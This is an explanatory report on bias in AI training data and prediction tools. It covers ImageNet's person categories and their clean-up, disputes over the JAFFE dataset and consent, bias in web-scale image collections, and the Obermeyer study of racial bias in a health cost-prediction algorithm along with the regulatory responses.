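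Crawford and Paglen object that IBM used the photographs without asking the people in them, and that measuring skulls recalls the nineteenth-century science that ranked races by head size. They add that "fairer" face recognition mostly makes surveillance more efficient.

The example supports the first half of their claim, because IBM could not balance its collection without deciding which differences between faces matter. The second half needs qualification. Every set of categories involves a choice, but that does not make all choices equally bad, and a system that stops misjudging darker-skinned women has improved in a way that matters to them. Better data still cannot settle whether the police should have the system at all, as Ochigame also argued.

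### The clean-up

Events happened in a different order from the one in Ruiz's headline, in which ImageNet removes the images "after art project reveals its racist bias". Yang and colleagues began their project on 1 September 2018. They disabled downloads of everything except the competition subset in January 2019 and submitted their paper for review in August. Crawford and Paglen's exhibition *Training Humans* opened at the Fondazione Prada in Milan on 12 September. The ImageNet team announced its findings on 17 September, two days before the date on the essay.

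Crawford and Paglen describe the January disappearance themselves. They also thank Olga Russakovsky, who co-wrote the study, so the two groups had had some contact. The publicity may have hurried the announcement but cannot have started the work. Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* credits Roulette with bringing "increased attention" to the problem, which seems about right.

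The study filtered the person categories twice:

| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Original person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Judged unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Remaining | 158 | 133,697 |

Twelve graduate students reviewed the categories in the first round. They marked a category unsafe if it was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or if it could offend when someone applied it wrongly, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. Ruiz reports 438 categories of the first kind and 1,155 of the second.

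In the second round, online workers rated from 1 to 5 how easily each remaining word called up a mental image, and the researchers kept words that averaged at least 4. "Rock star" passed with 4.86 and "hobbyist" failed with 1.20. "Daughter" got a perfect 5, even though a picture of a woman doesn't show whose daughter she is. Yang and colleagues admit this flaw, which arises because how easy a word is to imagine is a proxy for whether a photograph can show it.

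The researchers also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories. It did better on words that were easy to picture (63.8 per cent correct) than on the rest (53.0 per cent). Yet it scored 89 per cent on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed old artefacts. Crawford and Paglen could have cited this result as evidence that a classifier can apply a label very accurately without using any information about people.

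In 2019, Crawford and Paglen welcomed ImageNet's plan to filter the dataset as a first step, but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues. They took Roulette offline after 27 September that year. In March 2021, ImageNet announced that the filtered version was online and said it had deleted 2,702 categories (ImageNet, 2021). That would leave 130, but *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) counts 158 in the released data.

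Luccioni and Crawford found many remaining problems. The "rapper" category contains only Black men. The categories "stranger" and "friend" remain, although both depend on who is looking. About 25,000 images from deleted categories are still in the dataset under other labels; pictures once filed under "cover girl", for example, now appear under "G-string". Many of the pictures under "model" are pornographic. Luccioni and Crawford blame this partly on a failure to define "safe". The 2019 study did explain what its annotators should flag, but they judged words rather than pictures, and an inoffensive word can have degrading pictures attached.

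A review of 65 publicly available models trained on the large ImageNet found that only one had used the cleaned data. Another 24 had used the withdrawn 2011 version, and 38 had used Google's or Microsoft's own copies of it, which kept the deleted person categories. Most of the models were older than the clean-up, but only one of the 20 trained since then used the new version. This weakens the defence that the person labels hardly mattered because everyone used the small subset. Developers usually retrain such models for another task, so users would rarely see the insulting labels themselves, but nobody has traced what else carries over.

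### Lyons's objections

Before turning to ImageNet, Crawford and Paglen explain their three layers with JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women making facial expressions. They write that it was meant to help machines recognize emotions, and that it is based on the assumption of a fixed link between a person's face and true feelings.

Michael Lyons of Ritsumeikan University in Japan, who created JAFFE with two colleagues, says this is wrong. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he explains that in 1996 they asked ten volunteers to pose six expressions and a neutral face. Sixty other women rated how strongly each picture showed each expression, and the researchers compared the ratings with a mathematical model of human vision. They trained no classifier in that study and made no claim about what the volunteers felt. The pictures come with a written warning that the expressions are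 "never pure expressions of one emotion".

Lyons is plainly right about the original purpose. He also recounts that he and a computer-vision researcher, Zhengyou Zhang, soon trained a neural network on the pictures, and that JAFFE became a common benchmark for software that classifies expressions. Crawford and Paglen were therefore wrong about why JAFFE was made, but they had some reason to discuss it as a training set, and the mistake does not affect their evidence about ImageNet.

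His objection about consent is more serious. Crawford and Paglen had criticized both ImageNet and IBM for using people's photographs without permission. The women had agreed to non-commercial scientific research, but Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, reports that Crawford and Paglen showed their faces in Milan and again at a Prada fashion event in a Paris restaurant. Getty Images ended up selling a photograph in which one of the women was recognizable. Crawford had said in an interview that visitors who saw their own face could have it removed. Lyons replies that consent has to be obtained first, and that IBM made much the same offer for Diversity in Faces. The Fondazione Prada defended the exhibition as non-commercial scientific research, but that is hard to accept because the show charged for entry and sold a catalogue.

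Crawford and Paglen do not appear to have published an answer to either objection. Lyons writes in *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist* (2021) that he first wrote to Paglen in November 2019 and got a vague reply, and that a later exchange with both of them did not address his concerns. In September 2021 Paglen accused him on Twitter of harassment and called him a phrenologist.

By then the journal AI & Society had republished the essay, and its publisher had investigated a complaint from Lyons. In Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021), the journal's editor removed a figure over "copyright and consent concerns", along with the sentence about JAFFE's purpose. Crawford and Paglen's own clarifications in the notice deal only with captions and picture credits.

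### Labels in today's collections

Newer collections are far larger and have no list of categories like WordNet's. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion pictures from the web, about 900 times as many as ImageNet. Each picture comes with its alt-text, the description that a web page supplies for people who cannot see the image. The data still contains associations between words and kinds of people, even though nobody has to put "debtor" on a list.

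Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how often different groups appeared with crime-related captions in a collection of 400 million pictures. They used software to find about 200 million people and label each by apparent gender and race, then picked out the captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. Compared with their share of the whole collection, men appeared with these captions 57 per cent more often, Black people 51 per cent more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern about three times as often. White people appeared 22 per cent less often. A model learns these associations even when the caption does not call the person in the picture a criminal.

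They also compared the data with widely used models, which Roulette could not do. For some 2,000 words, mostly social roles and occupations, they measured how often each word appeared with pictures of women rather than men. They then measured how strongly CLIP, which matches pictures to text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures, linked the same words to women. The imbalance in the data predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the models' gender bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

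Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, studied 79,902 faces from a still larger collection and found that men, white people and young adults were overrepresented. Angry faces were disproportionately male and happy ones female. The finding about expressions is the least reliable, because the software used to classify them was right only 66 per cent of the time on its own benchmark and may itself reflect stereotypes.

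Both studies sort strangers by race and gender from their appearance, the practice Crawford and Paglen condemned. It is hard to see how else anyone could count who appears in hundreds of millions of pictures. Girrbach and colleagues call their labels "perceived", release them only on request, and report that even two human annotators agreed only moderately about race.

The alternative to having strangers label people is to ask people to describe themselves. Sony's AI research arm did this for FHIBE, a set of pictures released in November 2025 for testing whether software treats people fairly. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) also stresses consent and fair pay. Nature Asia reports that FHIBE's makers compared it with 27 existing datasets and found it more diverse, with stronger consent. They also found it difficult and expensive to make. FHIBE is for checking models, so developers still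 have to train them on a much larger dataset.

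## Racial bias in a health algorithm: the study by Obermeyer and colleagues

On 25 October 2019, *Science* published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that predicts the cost of a patient's medical care. Cost looks like a harmless label, whereas the faults in ImageNet's person labels were plain to anyone who read the list. The researchers found that the algorithm gave Black patients the same scores as white patients who were considerably healthier.

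The study does not name the product. Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, which comes from Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

### How the hospital used the score

Many American health systems run care management programmes that offer patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to help decide who gets a place.

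At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score were automatically identified for enrolment in the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw more information from the patients' records and considered whether the programme would help them. The data cover 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015.

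Obermeyer's team had the data that went into the algorithm, the scores that came out, and the patients' later costs and health. They also knew what the algorithm was built to predict. Most analysts cannot see inside widely used commercial algorithms, as Ruha Benjamin of Princeton University wrote in *Assessing Risk, Automating Racism* (2019), a commentary in the same issue of Science. They can show that results are unequal, but usually have to guess why.

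### Right about cost, wrong about health

The algorithm used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score was calibrated across races, which means that Black and white patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. They write this as

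E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where R is the score, Y is the outcome, W and B stand for white and Black patients, and E is the average.

Black and white patients with similar risk scores went on to have nearly equal health care costs. In the top 5 per cent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995.

The equation fails if Y is health. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The number of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The gap in blood sugar control implied a 30 per cent difference in death rates, judging by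 earlier research on diabetes.

Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients in the sample cost more on average, $8,442 against $7,540, but they were also much sicker, with 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2. The algorithm ranked them slightly higher than white patients overall, but not by as much as their health warranted. Leaving race out of the inputs could not prevent this, because the claims data already included the lower spending.

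Obermeyer and colleagues review likely reasons why less money goes to Black patients, though their study did not establish the cause. Even people with insurance may lack transport, time off work or child care. Some doctors treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients have good reason to distrust doctors. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The Black patients in Obermeyer's data also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they were getting care late.

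The two sides in the 2016 dispute over COMPAS used different measures of fairness. In this study, the same measure gives different results depending on which outcome Y stands for.

### How many more Black patients would qualify

The study contains several estimates of how the bias affected who got a place, and they answer different questions.

| Group | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Whole sample | 11.9% |
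| Above the 97th percentile of the original score | 17.7% |
| The same group after simulated swaps | 46.5% |
| Top 3% of a new algorithm trained on total cost | 14.1% |
| Top 3% of one trained on avoidable cost | 21.0% |
| Top 3% of one trained on chronic conditions | 26.7% |
| Patients who actually enrolled | 19.2% |

The rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, and stopped when the patients at the margin were equally healthy. They judged health by the conditions patients had in the year the score was supposed to predict, which no hospital could know in advance. The 46.5 per cent therefore shows how large the gap was, and a hospital should not expect a better algorithm to reach it. The study's abstract describes the patients in both figures as "receiving additional help",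 although the simulation covers only automatic identification.

The new algorithms are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained each one on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest, changing only the label, the outcome it predicts. Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The researchers use the term "label choice bias" for the way a reasonable-looking choice of what to predict changes who gets help.

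The switch made the algorithm only slightly worse at identifying high-cost patients. The patients ranked highest by the chronic-conditions version accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost version. For avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, which care management is best placed to reduce, the figures were 18.2 and 18.7 per cent.

Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could have corrected the score, but they barely did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients at each level of the score but picked them at random, the share would have been 18.3 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors undid a small part of the bias, but the evidence for even that is weak, because a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.83 in their own test).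 Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

### The manufacturer's test

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance, and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

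The two sides then tried replacing the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, while keeping the model and its inputs the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

This largely removes the worry that one hospital might be unusual, at least for the basic finding, but the results for enrolment and for the three new algorithms still come from a single hospital. The finding also doesn't automatically extend to other products. The study's figure of roughly 200 million people a year is an industry estimate for this whole class of tools, of which Impact Pro is only one. Another vendor, Milliman (2020), found no sign of racial bias, by the study's definition, in two of its own models for Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence, but other products may not share the bias.

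A more basic limit is that the study did not measure harm. Nobody tracked what happened to the Black patients who missed a place in care management. Obermeyer and colleagues assumed, as hospitals do, that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most from it. That is plausible, but some people may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference.

### The replies to the study

In the commentary, Benjamin imagines a modern risk tool assessing Henrietta Lacks, the Black cancer patient whose cells doctors took for research without her consent in 1951. The tool relies on predicted cost and underestimates the care she needs, so the hospital discharges her and her health rapidly gets worse. The story conveys what could be at stake, but Impact Pro selected people for extra support and did not decide whom to send home. Benjamin stays closer to the evidence when she writes that if a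 Black patient and a white patient both score too low for the programme, the Black patient is probably much sicker.

An Optum spokesman thanked the researchers and said that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". He added that Impact Pro has other features, including one that identifies gaps in a patient's care.

The first point is true, and the study's calibration results support it. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice, since the programmes exist partly to save money and the whole industry predicted cost. But hospitals were using the score to find people who needed help. Even a hospital that cared only about money would have had reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs, because care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies and tends to increase spending on things like primary care. That change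 alone would have raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent.

It is not clear whether any patient benefited from the corrected score. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the company and hoped to include the improvement in a later version. Optum did not comment then on whether it would adopt the change, and does not appear to have announced adopting it since.

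### Later work on labels and outcomes

Changing the label requires good data on health. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that if developers have only the proxy, giving a model every available input can make its predictions worse, although this is the usual advice.

Their main example is crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district. The police are more likely to arrest that person again. Yet that person has probably committed fewer offences, because heavy policing leads to more arrests per offence. Adding the district to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime. In general, a developer should leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is linked to the proxy in one direction and to the true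 outcome in the other. They prove this for models in which the extra input has a linear effect.

They then tried the idea on the data that Obermeyer's team had released, an artificial version of the hospital records that protects patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and the other with 128, which excluded past spending and demographic details such as race, sex and age. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had. So a hospital that has to use cost as its label could still reduce the bias, although this result needs checking on real records.

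Goel also co-wrote *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024), a review that questions how researchers judge fairness. It argues that algorithms should be judged by whether their decisions leave people better or worse off. Treating every group at the same rate can leave some people worse off. In data from a lung cancer screening trial, 62 per cent of white people and 74 per cent of Black people had a risk above 2 per cent, the level at which a scan is expected to do more good than harm. Screening 62 per cent of each group would mean refusing scans to Black people with risks between 2 and about 2.6 per cent, who would probably have benefited, and scanning Asian and Hispanic people with risks as low as 1.2 per cent, for whom the harms probably outweigh the benefits.

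Coots and colleagues accept the finding about Impact Pro and treat it as a clear case in which help went to the wrong people because of a bad label. By their standard, a larger Black share of the programme is an improvement here because the patients who would gain places are sicker than those who would lose them, not because a larger share is fairer in itself. This reasoning depends on the untested assumption that sicker patients benefit more.

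### What regulators did

Linda Lacewell, New York's financial services superintendent, and Howard Zucker, the state's health commissioner, responded at once, writing to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes their view that the results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". The regulators do not appear to have published a finding.

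In May 2024, almost five years after the study, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a federal rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers everything from paper flowcharts to AI. The rule applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains the duties of hospitals, insurers and others who use the tools. The general ban took effect in July 2024. Since May 2025 users have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any risk of discrimination from them.

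The focus on inputs is an odd lesson to draw from Impact Pro. The duty to identify would cover the tool because it used age and sex, which are both on the list, although La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, cite it as the kind of tool the duty would miss because it left out race. But a hospital could meet the duty without finding the problem. One check HHS suggests is whether a tool's output changes with the race, sex or age it records, and this would reveal nothing about race if the tool didn't record it.

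La Cava and colleagues also warn that the rule may push developers to drop race from tools that would be inaccurate for some groups without it. They would rather hospitals start with tools for conditions where outcomes are already known to differ between groups. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* makes the simpler proposal of extending the duty to every tool. That would be a lot of work, since a review of one kidney formula with two variables took ten months, although HHS assumed that an organization could review all its tools in an hour.

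In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). How far HHS will enforce it is uncertain. By spring 2025 the department had taken down several online guides to compliance, and the American College of Radiology found its intentions "less clear".

A change in how HHS applies an older law may matter more. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and HHS had long read it to cover practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for effects alone. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes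 that the change is limited to Title VI, so the section 1557 rule keeps its wording. But section 1557 relies on Title VI for enforcement against racial discrimination. Obermeyer and colleagues presented the bias in Impact Pro as inadvertent, so a regulator that looks only for intent would have little basis for acting on it.

### Obermeyer before Congress

Obermeyer and his colleagues were polite about the manufacturer in the 2019 study. In testimony to the Senate, Obermeyer (2024) was more critical, describing "a family of poorly-designed AI algorithms" with large-scale racial bias, though he granted that their goal was laudable.

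By the end of 2025, Obermeyer's main message was that medicine needs more AI. In *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, written for a House committee, Obermeyer (2025) argued that AI can cut costs and improve care at once. His main example was a system his team had trained to predict sudden cardiac death from heart tracings. He asked for faster access to health records, simpler approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Medicare payment for AI of proven value. He discussed bias in only one sentence, writing that proper evaluation can catch and prevent it. He also disclosed that he had co-founded Dandelion Health, which supplies health data and helps to evaluate medical AI, so he has a commercial interest in some of these proposals.

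The kind of access to data that he wants made the 2019 study possible, but his proposal for the FDA fits less well with what the study found. He wants the agency to test predictions on new data from a representative population, which he sums up as "Does AI predict what it says it does?" Impact Pro would probably have passed, because it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. To find the bias, the FDA would also have to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.
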